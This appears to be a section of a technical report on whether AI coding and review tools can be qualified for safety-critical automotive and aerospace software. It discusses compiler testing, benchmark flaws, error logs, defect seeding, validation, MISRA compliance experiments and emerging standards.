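Errors made by AI evaluation tools are the most likely to go undetected. If an AI coding tool leaves out the range check in the brake software, the faulty function stays in the project, where a test, a later reviewer or a broken sensor can expose it. If an AI reviewer approves that function, it leaves only a report without findings, which looks the same for correct and faulty code. The miss is discovered only if something else finds the error and somebody then looks up which tool approved the code. If the reviewer approves 3,600 changes in six months and nobody checks them again, its record will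 look as clean as that of a program that approves everything.

### Faults in widely used compilers

Engineers had used C compilers for decades when Yang, Chen and colleagues tested them with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Csmith generates only programs that have a single meaning under the C standard, so when two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

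Researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested silently turned some valid programs into wrong code, including several that companies routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems. Finding such errors in the commercial compilers took only a few hours of testing. A version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison of the kind used in range checks, so that 1 counted as greater than 255 at every optimisation level.

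Supporters of track records can reply that engineers do not write random programs. When Yang and colleagues compiled a million random programs with successive versions of LLVM, version 2.4 produced wrong code in about 7.5% of tests and version 2.8 in 0.0002%. Version 2.4 would have been useless if it had failed that often on ordinary code, so its users' good experience was evidence about ordinary code. But Yang and colleagues point out that embedded software, unusual compiler options and automatically generated code can all use less-tested parts of a compiler, and safety-relevant projects often involve all three.

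Finding no errors is informative when the same search has found them in similar tools. One example is CompCert, a compiler whose optimisation steps have a formal proof of correctness. Csmith found errors in its unproved parts, but none of the optimisation errors it had found in every other compiler it tested. After the developers extended the proof, about six years of processor time spent testing the new development version revealed no wrong code.

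Even a proven search method can miss bugs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) report that when the program generator Csmith had almost stopped finding new bugs in GCC and LLVM, other techniques still found large numbers of them. They explain that a generator stops finding bugs when its biases keep it from reaching the compiler's remaining faulty parts. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson later used a modified version, CsmithEdge, to find seven previously unknown bugs that made compilers generate wrong code and that intensive testing with the original had missed. Static analysers, the conventional counterpart of AI evaluation tools, also have hidden faults. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) describes using Csmith, with some extra effort, to find bugs in them.

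### Test sets with undetected flaws

AI developers have had a similar experience with the test sets they use to measure coding ability. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change counts as correct. The tests therefore do the same job as an evaluation tool, although they are not AI tools.

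OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate problem. Developers widely reported scores on it for the next 18 months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then described an audit in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, rejecting other correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the problem description did not mention.

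The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI selected because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct solutions is one reason a model might keep failing. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of all 500, and the audit gives no flaw rate for the other 362.

This selection was also unlikely to include problems with the opposite flaw, a test that accepts a wrong solution, because such a test lets models pass. This flaw is more dangerous for a safety-relevant project, because it corresponds to a reviewer who approves faulty code. Suspicious success can reveal some problems of this kind. OpenAI first noticed signs that its models had seen solutions during training when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible.

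In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI now estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken.

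The two groups disagreed most about tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks (about 69), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). Checkers who broadly agree on how many tasks are broken can therefore differ by a factor of two on how often the main problem is one that hides errors. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

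### What a flat revert rate measures

Companies usually judge AI coding tools by figures that their development systems already collect. One is the revert rate, the share of changes that only undo an earlier change. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at this company.

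Among the 564 developers with enough active months, the average number of pull requests per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that engineers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the revert rate declined slightly. The company seems to have doubled its output without making more errors per change.

The flat revert rate is good evidence that the AI tools did not often break the product in ways that users or engineers noticed immediately, since those failures would have led to more reverts. But a missing range check has no effect until a sensor breaks, so nobody has a reason to undo the change. Even an engineer who discovers the omission will probably add the check in a new pull request, which does not count as a revert.

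The company's ability to notice errors may also have changed. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84% over the same period. The decline in human review may be part of a wider trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that human reviewers at 224 organisations wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code than before, a possible sign of reduced attention.

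The revert rate can stay the same while errors increase if the company also notices fewer of them. Suppose 1% of changes originally contain an error that deserves a revert, and the company notices and reverts 60% of them. Its revert rate is 0.6%. If the error rate rises to 1.5% and the company notices only 40%, the revert rate is still 0.6%. Nothing in the data shows that this happened, but the revert rate cannot rule it out.

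He and colleagues also checked how often developers submitted a bug fix within seven days of a pull request. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written pull requests than after others. They also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so they were probably just busier. The researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not connect a fix to the change that had caused the error. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and add that their measures miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability.

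### Following AI-written code after merging

Studies of open-source projects come closer to counting errors, because they follow particular changes or lines of code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 4,505 merged pull requests from coding agents for 30 days. A verified fix followed 4.5% of them and 2.6% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans (uncertainty range 1.10 to 2.39).

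In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), Xia and Miller followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for a year. Developers changed or deleted agent-written and human-written lines at about the same rate, but they did so to correct a defect 1.49 times as often when the lines were agent-written. By contrast, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that, across more than 60 million bug fixes, the previous change to the same file came from an AI agent less often than the agents' share of all changes would predict.

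Measurement choices explain some of this disagreement. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied the methods of five published studies to one data set, and changing a single choice was enough to change each result. The higher correction rate that Xia and Miller found depends on how researchers decide whether a change was a correction. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgements, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, about as well as a second human.

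How long code stays unchanged is an even weaker measure of its quality. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found that developers in 215 projects did not modify agent code sooner than human code, and warn that a modification does not imply a defect. For safety, it matters more that unmodified code can still be defective, since a function missing a range check can stay unchanged for years.

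All these studies depend on somebody having noticed a problem and changed something. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) avoids this by running a static analyser on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. It finds new quality issues in the merged code, including a smaller number of bugs that were often severe, and concludes that merging does not reliably indicate quality. However, the analyser also misses some kinds of error.

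Agent code may need somewhat more correction than human code, but the evidence is not firm. A company cannot use these results to estimate its rate of hazardous escaped errors. A fix rate of 4.5% means 450 changes in 10,000, whereas the company in the previous section wants fewer than one hazardous error in 10,000. Most fixes probably concern harmless errors, and many hazardous errors would take longer than 30 days to appear.

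### A usable error log

A company that wants to rely on its own record therefore has to collect better data than a version history provides. It has to log every accepted change, including those without errors.

| Entry | Example for the brake software | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of use | One accepted change, as defined in advance | Counting trials |
| Task type | Function that checks and converts one sensor value | Recalculating the error rate for a different mix of tasks |
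| Tool configuration | Model version, instructions, permissions, connected tools | Separating the records of different tools |
| Completed checks | Review done, 14 of 14 tests returned a result | Telling a clean change from an unchecked one |
| Error and severity | Missing range check, could make the brakes fail | Counting hazardous errors separately |
| Where caught | Engineer's editor, review, test, audit or use | Estimating how many errors got through |
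| Earlier approvals | AI reviewer approved the change | Charging a miss to the evaluation tool |

The last entry provides a track record for an evaluation tool. Each time a later step finds an error, the log shows whether the tool had examined that code and passed it.

Logging has to begin before the engineer saves a change to the project's version history, because that history does not show errors that somebody corrects before saving. *Between the Commits* (2026) uses transcripts of work sessions to examine a program written entirely by AI. In 105 cases where the model generated code, the transcripts show four errors in the code, eight in the tests and three tests that the model should have updated. Some sessions were missing from the analysis because of incomplete records, which is a good reason to have a program write the log entries automatically.

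The record must rate an error's severity separately from the stage at which someone caught it. A missing range check that the first reviewer spots never endangers anyone, but it shows that the tool makes dangerous errors of this kind. The team needs such entries to estimate how many similar errors the reviewer missed.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

Defect seeding, suggested earlier for testing reviewers, can also measure all of a project's checks together. Someone who takes no part in the checks adds errors of the relevant types to AI-written changes and keeps a secret list of them. The team then reviews and tests the changes as usual. Afterwards, the team removes every planted error and verifies that none remain, because any left behind would be a hazard.

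The result can be used to estimate how many errors escaped from the number caught. Suppose the checks find 90% of the planted errors and catch 45 dangerous errors made by the tool over 3,600 real changes. The tool has then probably made about 50 dangerous errors (45 / 0.9), of which about five escaped, though the record may still list none. Five errors in 3,600 changes is a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻³, which is higher than the bound of 8 × 10⁻⁴ that the clean record seemed to support.

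A team can also correct that bound directly. It obviously cannot plant errors in cars that it sells, but it can have engineers audit all 3,600 accepted changes again and plant errors in the copy they examine. If the auditors find 20 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate d is 40%. A real escaped error then has a 40% chance of entering the log, so a tool with error rate p produces logged errors at a rate of only p × d. The probability of an empty log after n changes is about e^(−npd). Setting this to 5% gives:

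p = 3.0 / (n × d) = 3.0 / (3,600 × 0.4) ≈ 2 × 10⁻³

The 95% bound is therefore about 2 × 10⁻³ instead of 8 × 10⁻⁴, as if the company had collected only 1,440 changes with perfect detection.

| Detection rate | 95% bound after 3,600 changes without a logged error | Changes needed to support 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 70% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | about 43,000 |
| 40% | 2 × 10⁻³ | 75,000 |
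| 10% | 8 × 10⁻³ | 300,000 |

At 600 changes a month and 40% detection, reaching the original target of 10⁻⁴ would take more than ten years instead of 50 months. The detection rate is uncertain, because finding 20 of 50 errors is compatible with true rates from about 28% to 54%. A cautious team would use the lower figure, which raises the bound to 3 × 10⁻³.

The correction works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. People tend to plant errors they can easily imagine, and reviewers can easily imagine them too. Real errors from the past are a useful alternative. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, then gave AI reviewers the original changes without mentioning the bugs. On 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, the best reviewer found 71.9% of the bugs within its first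 five comments.

Within that average, the reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those that humans had missed at first. Errors that people miss also seem harder for AI reviewers, so a rate measured on easy errors will overstate how many of the missed ones an AI reviewer finds. Results were also much worse on 800 tasks from one company's private code, where understanding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Yang and colleagues advise developers to build such a test from their own projects, but even that test can contain only bugs that somebody eventually found.

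Comparing the results of two independent checkers is another way to estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second checker found half of the errors that the first one found, so it probably found about half of all errors, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. If the checkers tend to miss the same errors, their lists overlap more than they would if the checkers were independent, and the estimate is too low. This is likely when both checkers are based on the same language model.

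A team should calculate the detection rate separately for each type of error, because an average can hide a type that nobody finds. In the reactor accident from the first section, the programmers had misunderstood which variables the computer was supposed to leave unchanged. Auditors with the same misunderstanding would find none of the resulting errors, no matter how many functions they read. With a detection rate of zero, the formula gives no bound, however many clean changes the team records.

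## Validation, and tools whose behaviour cannot be fully specified

A record of use covers only the tasks that came up and the errors that somebody noticed. In tool validation, a tester chooses the tasks and decides in advance what counts as a correct result. Validation works well for compilers and static analysers, but for a language model it depends on whether anyone can say what the tool should have done.

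### How a team validates a conventional tool

A team that relies on a static analyser to find reads outside a table first writes requirements for that function. One might be that the analyser reports every read whose index can go past the table's last entry. The analyser may also measure code complexity, but the team needs no requirement for this if the project does not use the result.

The next step is to write tests with expected results. The brake controller's table has 101 entries, numbered 0 to 100, so a read of entry 101 must produce a warning and a read of entry 100 must not. Other tests place the same error in a loop, behind a pointer or in a function called from another file. Some test programs have to be correct, because otherwise an analyser that warned about everything would pass.

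A test's expected results must not come from the software being tested. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example of a test that a language model might write for a temperature conversion function. The test compares the function's result with that of a second call to the same function, so it can never fail.

The team then runs the tests with the same tool version, settings and operating system that the project uses. ISO 26262 also requires the team to examine how the tool reacts to abnormal conditions, such as incomplete input. An analyser that skips a file it cannot open and still reports no errors would be dangerous in normal work too.

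Finally, the team analyses every failure, works out how it could affect the product and records how the project will avoid or detect it. If the analyser misses reads through pointers, for example, the coding rules can forbid such reads, or an engineer can check them by hand. A tool with known faults can therefore pass validation, as long as the project follows these measures.

The language standard defines the expected results for a compiler. In C, incrementing an unsigned eight-bit variable that holds 255 sets it to 0, and a tester can write down that answer before running anything. Compiler test suites contain thousands of small programs that test rules like this one, including invalid programs that the compiler must reject.

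In aviation, the requirements for this procedure are DO-330's tool operational requirements, which describe the tool from the user's side. They cover its place in the project, its operating environment, its input and output formats, the functions the project relies on, and how it responds to faulty input. At TQL-5, the least strict level, qualification consists mainly of writing these requirements and showing that the installed tool meets them. Stricter levels also require evidence about how the supplier designed and built the tool.

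A limited number of tests is enough only because each test represents many similar cases. Validas illustrates this with a program that calculates an AI model's accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of answers. A tester sorts the possible inputs into classes, such as all answers correct or all answers wrong, and adds edge cases such as an empty test set, where the program would divide by zero. The program performs the same division for 70 correct answers out of 100 as for 71, so the tester needs to test only one of them.

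### Unspecified tasks and unknown mechanisms

An engineer can type any request into an AI coding tool, so a tester cannot list every possible input. Most requests also have many acceptable answers. For example, two engineers would write a brake function differently, and both versions could be right. There is no equivalent of the C standard for settling disputed cases, and nobody can tell how a model handles sensor values by reading its weights.

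These difficulties have two separate causes. If a task has no specification, a tester cannot tell whether an answer is correct. Even a tester who can judge every answer has little reason to expect the next one to be as good if the tool's mechanism is unknown. A compiler translates all additions of the same type by the same rules, but a language model might include a range check when the request mentions a "sensor" and omit it when the request mentions a "transducer".

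A task can be well specified even if the tool's mechanism is opaque. Reviewers can clearly tell whether any function the assistant writes meets the earlier requirement that sensor functions treat every value outside the stated range as a sensor fault. The instruction "Make this module easier to maintain" gives them no such clear criterion, and the same would be true if a fully understood program did the work.

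Researchers have used such specified tasks to judge language models. In *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification*, Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues (2025) had ten models write C code for three real automotive safety modules. They judged functional correctness by formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check whether a program meets a formal specification. In *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025) ran AI-written driving functions through fixed traffic scenarios in a simulator that Volvo Cars uses to verify its own functions. They based their main evaluation on an evasive lane change instead of adaptive cruise control, because the models' training data may have included plenty of public cruise control code.

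In both experiments, somebody first had to specify what the code should do. A specification can have the same gap as the code, for example if it defines the brake pressure for positions from 0 to 100 but not for 130. A verifier would then accept a function without the range check. Writing complete specifications also takes time, and a team that needs a page of formal conditions for 20 lines of code may save little by having an AI tool write the code.

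### What a team can still test

The most useful step is to restrict the tool to a task that the team can specify and check. For example, an AI reviewer could be used only to report C functions in which an input value reaches a table index without a range check. The team can write 300 varied functions with this fault and 300 without it. If the reviewer finds all 300 faults, its miss rate for functions like those in the test is below about 1% at 95% confidence, by the formula in the earlier section on successful use. The reviewer may be poor at finding other errors, but the project would not rely on it for those.

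Narrower tasks can also improve results. Semiconductor Engineering's *Workflow-Level Design for Trustworthy GenAI Integration in Vehicle Systems* (2026) presents a study in which a single large prompt missed critical changes between versions of a long specification. Processing the specification section by section, with varied samples and simple text checks, gave more complete and correct results.

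For somewhat broader tasks, a team can draw a random sample from its real work and have engineers judge the answers. This gives an error rate for the project's own operational profile without months of waiting, although supporting a rate below 10⁻³ takes 3,000 tasks without an error. Random samples contain few rare cases. If 1% of the functions read a sensor whose values fall as the driver presses the pedal, a sample of 300 tasks contains three of them on average and has about a 5% chance of containing none. The team should therefore write a second set of rare tasks and keep its results separate, since mixing the two would distort the error rate.

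When nobody knows the right answer, a tester can compare two answers that should be related in a known way, a method called metamorphic testing. If the team renames the variables in a request, the new code should behave exactly like the old code. If the team raises the upper limit in the request from 100 to 120, only that limit should change. If the team deletes a range check from a function, an AI reviewer should report at least one more problem. These tests take little effort because a program can produce thousands of pairs. However, they reveal only inconsistency, so an assistant that always leaves out the range check will pass the renaming test.

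Evidence about how a model was trained is harder to use. In *CertiCoder*, Gou, Yao and colleagues train models to follow a set of safety coding rules, using outcomes verified by checking tools. That is a good reason to expect fewer violations, but only tests of the finished model can confirm it. In *Generation and Verification*, researchers from Amazon and the car supplier AUMOVIO trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on AUMOVIO's production code. The version they trained after removing near-duplicates from the data produced the fewest violations of the Qwen variants on C++ functions but the most on C functions. This would have been very hard to predict from the training method alone.

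Bloomfield and Rushby regard testing alone as insufficient for assurance (*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, 2024). For conventional tools, knowledge of the design fills much of the gap that tests leave. A team using an opaque model lacks this knowledge and has to compensate with a larger sample or a narrower task.

### Experiments with coding rules

Coding rules are among the few parts of the job with a complete written standard. The MISRA guidelines forbid or discourage constructs in C and C++ that are ambiguous or easy to misuse, such as implicit conversions from signed to unsigned numbers. A static analyser can check many of the rules, so researchers can measure how well language models follow them.

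In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for a C++ program that implemented popular checksum algorithms and was "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. None of the programs complied with the 2008 edition. DeepSeek-V3's program had the fewest violations, 13, but did not compile. GPT-4o's had 18, Microsoft Copilot's 25, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 32 and Meta AI's 67.

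The violation totals don't reliably show how dangerous the code is. In GPT-4o's program, 12 of the 18 violations came from a single line of test data, and Umer traces only one of the 18 to the core of the checksum algorithms. There was only one program per chatbot, so the ranking could also be due to chance. Umer found that every model could correct individual violations when he pointed them out, but only ChatGPT consistently resolved all the targeted violations across complete pieces of code.

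*Generation and Verification* also summarises a 2025 study by Pavel and colleagues, who found high rates of syntax violations and conflicts with programming interfaces in code from GPT-4 variants and considered these a safety risk. A compiler would catch most syntax violations, but a call that misuses an interface can compile and still do the wrong thing.

A larger experiment, *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%*, tested four models on 26 tasks against the 2023 edition of MISRA C++, with 20 runs under each condition. Without special instructions, the models produced 23 to 29 violations per 1,000 lines. Most broke an advisory rule against using the standard names for integer types. Adding short instructions about the three, five or ten rules that each model broke most often reduced violations by 44% to 83%. GPT-5 and o3 reached 3.9 to 4.5 violations per 1,000 lines.

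The instructions significantly reduced the share of programs that passed their functional tests, for GPT-4.1 when given three rules and for o3 when given ten. A team that validated only rule compliance would have counted the instructions as an improvement in both cases.

*Generation and Verification* (October 2026) reports the only one of these experiments that compares AI output with human work. Its simplified checkers search for text patterns that break rules AUMOVIO considers important. On 574 C functions, AI-written code had fewer violations than the code AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped. The researchers attribute this to what the checkers measure and do not claim that the AI code was better. The models received the full rule sets in their prompts, while the engineers had written their code before the assistant existed.

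| Experiment | Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umer | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Copilot, Meta AI | One program each, MISRA C++:2008 | 13 to 67 violations per program |
| *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* | Four models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 | 26 tasks, MISRA C++:2023 | 23 to 29 violations per 1,000 lines, or 3.9 to 4.5 for GPT-5 and o3 with instructions |
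| *Generation and Verification* | Qwen3-32B, Claude Sonnet 4, Amazon Nova Pro | 822 functions, AUMOVIO's simplified rules | At best 1.22 coding-rule violations per C function and 1.25 per C++ function |

The figures do not form a trend. Umer's programs had 52 to 69 lines, so his results correspond to roughly 220 to 1,290 violations per 1,000 lines. These rates are much higher than in the larger experiment, but the tasks and the edition of the rules were different. None of the experiments covers the strongest models of 2026, which may well do better.

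Even perfect compliance with MISRA rules would not qualify an AI coding tool. Gou and colleagues point out that a C program can compile and pass its tests while breaking those rules, and the reverse is also possible. A brake function can follow every rule about types and conversions and still treat a pedal sensor reading of 130 as 100, because the rules do not cover what the sensor's readings mean.

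### Standards for AI in development

Standards bodies have begun to deal with AI in safety work. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI that helps design and develop safety functions as well as AI inside the product. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted the same text as a national standard.

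TR 5469, for example, classifies AI along two lines. One is the usage level, which describes where the AI is used. Levels A1 and A2 are for AI inside a safety-relevant system, and B1 and B2 are for AI used only during development. Level C covers AI with an indirect influence on a safety function, and D covers AI that has no influence because the design separates it well enough.

An AI coding tool belongs in B1 or B2, but the boundary is open to interpretation. Under the wording of TR 5469, B1 applies if the *function developed with AI* can make automated decisions. The brake function switches to its safe fallback by itself, so it would be B1 however thoroughly an engineer reviewed the code. Validas instead classifies by the tool's role, with AI that influences code or tests in B1 and AI that only assists engineers in B2.

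The technology class describes how well existing methods can deal with the AI. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. No known set of methods can do so for Class III. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, so a language model is at best a Class II tool. Levels A1 to C also allow the model to learn only during development, so an assistant that kept learning from its users would not fit these levels.

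The Class III entry can be consistent with Validas' view that existing standards can handle AI development tools, although the two seem to conflict, because a standard can also handle a tool by requiring the team to verify everything it produces. Validas describes TCL1 this way and warns that the checking may cost more than qualifying the tool. A team can use TR 5469 to recognise that a language model needs extra methods, but the report's classification does not specify which tests would qualify a particular model. TR 5469 lists the lack of a specification fixed in advance, limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour among the problems of verifying AI systems.

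ISO and IEC are developing TR 5469 into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. According to BSI, the draft part with application examples covers AI that helps to design, develop and verify safety functions, and the joint working group combines experts on AI and on functional safety. According to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could become the first international guidance written specifically on this subject. The series is still unfinished. The part with examples was at the committee stage when its comment and voting period closed on 10 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The draft third edition of IEC 61508's software part already uses similar technology classes.

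In aviation, EUROCAE and SAE are preparing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which ELISA says is planned for publication at the end of 2026. It covers aeronautical products that contain AI, so an AI coding tool used only on the ground would probably still fall under DO-330.

### Doubts in aviation and space

Seres concludes that qualifying a language model under DO-330 is "currently not feasible". He proposes that space and aviation projects instead trace every piece of AI-generated data and record whether someone has reviewed it. Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells software for this kind of tracking, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

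His conclusion is well supported for an AI coding tool at TQL-1. That level requires evidence that the supplier derived the tool's design from its requirements and its code from the design, and a model's weights have no such derivation. His conclusion is less certain for TQL-5, which demands much less. A supplier could write operational requirements for a review tool that looks only for missing range checks, run an open-weight model with repeatable answers and test it on thousands of functions. An authority might still refuse to qualify the tool, since the tests would not show how the model performs on a function that differs from all of them.

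Language models have also been proposed as an aid to writing or assessing assurance arguments, which explain, with evidence, why a system is safe enough. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works on the subject, eight of which studied how well the models performed. They conclude that none of this research demonstrated that the models were effective, and they call the tools "experimental".

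Their criticism concerns the tests more than the scores. Some studies tested a model's knowledge of the notation for such arguments, although the answers are in manuals on the internet. Others checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one case, the model had to find reasons to doubt 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully matched more than half of the known reasons. But the examples had been published before the models' training data was collected, so the models may have been repeating them. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what a real aircraft project has to show.

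Graydon and Lehman also doubt that human supervision solves the problem. Checking a finished argument is a different task from thinking one through, and nobody knows how well people do the checking. They suggest comparing the models with cheaper aids for engineers, such as a checklist of common weaknesses.

Kirilenko (2025), in *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development*, accepts that a qualified person must sign off the argument and proposes limiting the model to summarising test results and analyser reports that engineers can trace and rerun. He works for the testing-tool vendor Parasoft, but he concedes that the tool is pointless if saving ten hours requires ten extra hours of review. His restriction also makes validation easier, because a tester can compare a summary with its source.

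Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, questions how well people do in the comparison with AI. He expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, will one day have to justify not using it. That change would require evidence that AI does at least as well as people, a comparison Graydon and Lehman also want to see.

The National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes a newer trial, in which an AI tool drafted a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis. The tool retrieved engineering data from the project's central source and combined them. However, immature software and the limited choice of models in the US government's cloud held back its technical performance, so the trial does not settle the matter. The NASA survey is also too old to cover the models of 2026, though its objections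 to the tests apply to any model.

### Validation compared with the other routes

Validation and a record of use complement each other because their tasks come from different sources. Testers can produce rare cases on purpose, but engineers do things that no tester thought of. One may paste in a requirement that is half German and half English, or ask the assistant to merge two versions of a function that colleagues edited at the same time. If the assistant drops a range check during the merge, the team can see from the error log that its tests left out this kind of task, and add it.

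Validation also works better when tools change. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* lists drift and supply-chain changes among the ways AI differs from conventional software, and a team can rerun its tests after either. The table compares all four routes in ISO 26262.

| Route | Evidence needed | What it shows | What an AI tool lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Documented, comparable use of the same version, with systematic error records | How rarely errors came to light in the work the tool has done | A version that lasts long enough, and a reliable way to notice its errors |
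| Evaluation of the tool's development process | An assessment of the supplier's process against a recognised standard | That the supplier controls changes, tests and known faults | A firm link between the training process and the answer to a particular request |
| Tool validation | Requirements for the functions used, tests with expected results, an analysis of every failure | That the tool performs the tested functions in the project's configuration | A specification for open-ended tasks, and a reason to expect untested requests to go as well as tested ones |
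| Development to a safety standard | Requirements, design, reviews and tests of the tool itself | That the supplier systematically avoided and removed faults in the tool | A design that engineers can review, because training produces the weights |

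## Checking the output instead of trusting the tool

None of the four qualification routes fits an AI coding tool well, so the most practical strategy today is to leave the tool unqualified, as ISO 26262 allows at TCL1, and check everything it writes. The team then has to justify its trust in the checks, which requires knowing which errors each check can reveal and whether several checks miss the same ones.

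### What each check cannot see

Human review rules out the fewest errors. Reviewers can overlook missing lines, changes in other files, and timing problems, which are hard to spot in source code. But a reviewer who knows cars may ask why the requirement gives a pedal range of 0 to 1,000, while an automatic check of the code against that requirement can't show whether the range itself is right.

Fatigue does not affect requirement-based tests, but they reveal only errors that one of the chosen inputs triggers. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) built test suites for 224 programming problems. The suites ran 94.8% of the branches in correct sample programs and detected 86.1% of the versions made by introducing small deliberate changes. Some of the undetected versions behaved exactly like the original,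 but high coverage clearly does not guarantee that tests will detect every wrong line.

A qualified static analyser also examines paths that no test runs, but it does not check whether a sensor reading is plausible. If code reduces a faulty sensor's reading of 130 to 100, the read from the brake table stays within bounds and the analyser reports nothing, yet the car brakes as if the driver had pressed the pedal fully.

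Comparing the code with a second implementation can reveal such errors of meaning. A program feeds the same million inputs to both versions and lists every difference in their outputs, so nobody has to work out the right answers beforehand. This method misses errors that both versions make in the same way.

A machine-checked proof that the code meets a formal specification covers all inputs, including those nobody thought of. Even an unreliable AI tool can write the proof, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs. But if the specification wrongly gives the upper limit as 1,000, the proof can be valid even though the code accepts 130, which it should reject. The proof also depends on assumptions about the compiler, the processor and the sensor's timing. If the same AI tool writes both the code and the specification, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

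### A car supplier's separate checking tool

In *Generation and Verification*, Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO divide their coding assistant into three tools. One generates a function from its signature, documentation and requirements, one edits existing code, and one verifies code, including code written by hand, against a set of rules. Developers can start the verification themselves because a model that has just written a function is poorly suited to deciding whether that function needs closer review.

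The study's data came from AUMOVIO's production code. Comments in that code cite requirements by number. The researchers inserted the full texts so that a model's input would state, for example, that a function must check whether engine speed is between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. They collected more than 6,000 functions and held back 822 for evaluation, 574 in C and 248 in C++. The table gives the average number of rule violations per function.

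| Author of the code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on AUMOVIO code | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| The same, near-duplicates removed | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompted | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
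| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, every model had fewer coding violations than the engineers because, according to the researchers, the models tended to add guards to each function, such as a test that a pointer is valid. The engineers often left out such a test because the calling function had already made it. The pattern checkers cannot detect that earlier test, so they counted a violation. In a small controller, the extra guards also take up memory and make running times harder to predict. In C++, where the rules deal more with AUMOVIO's own conventions, the engineers had the fewest coding violations.

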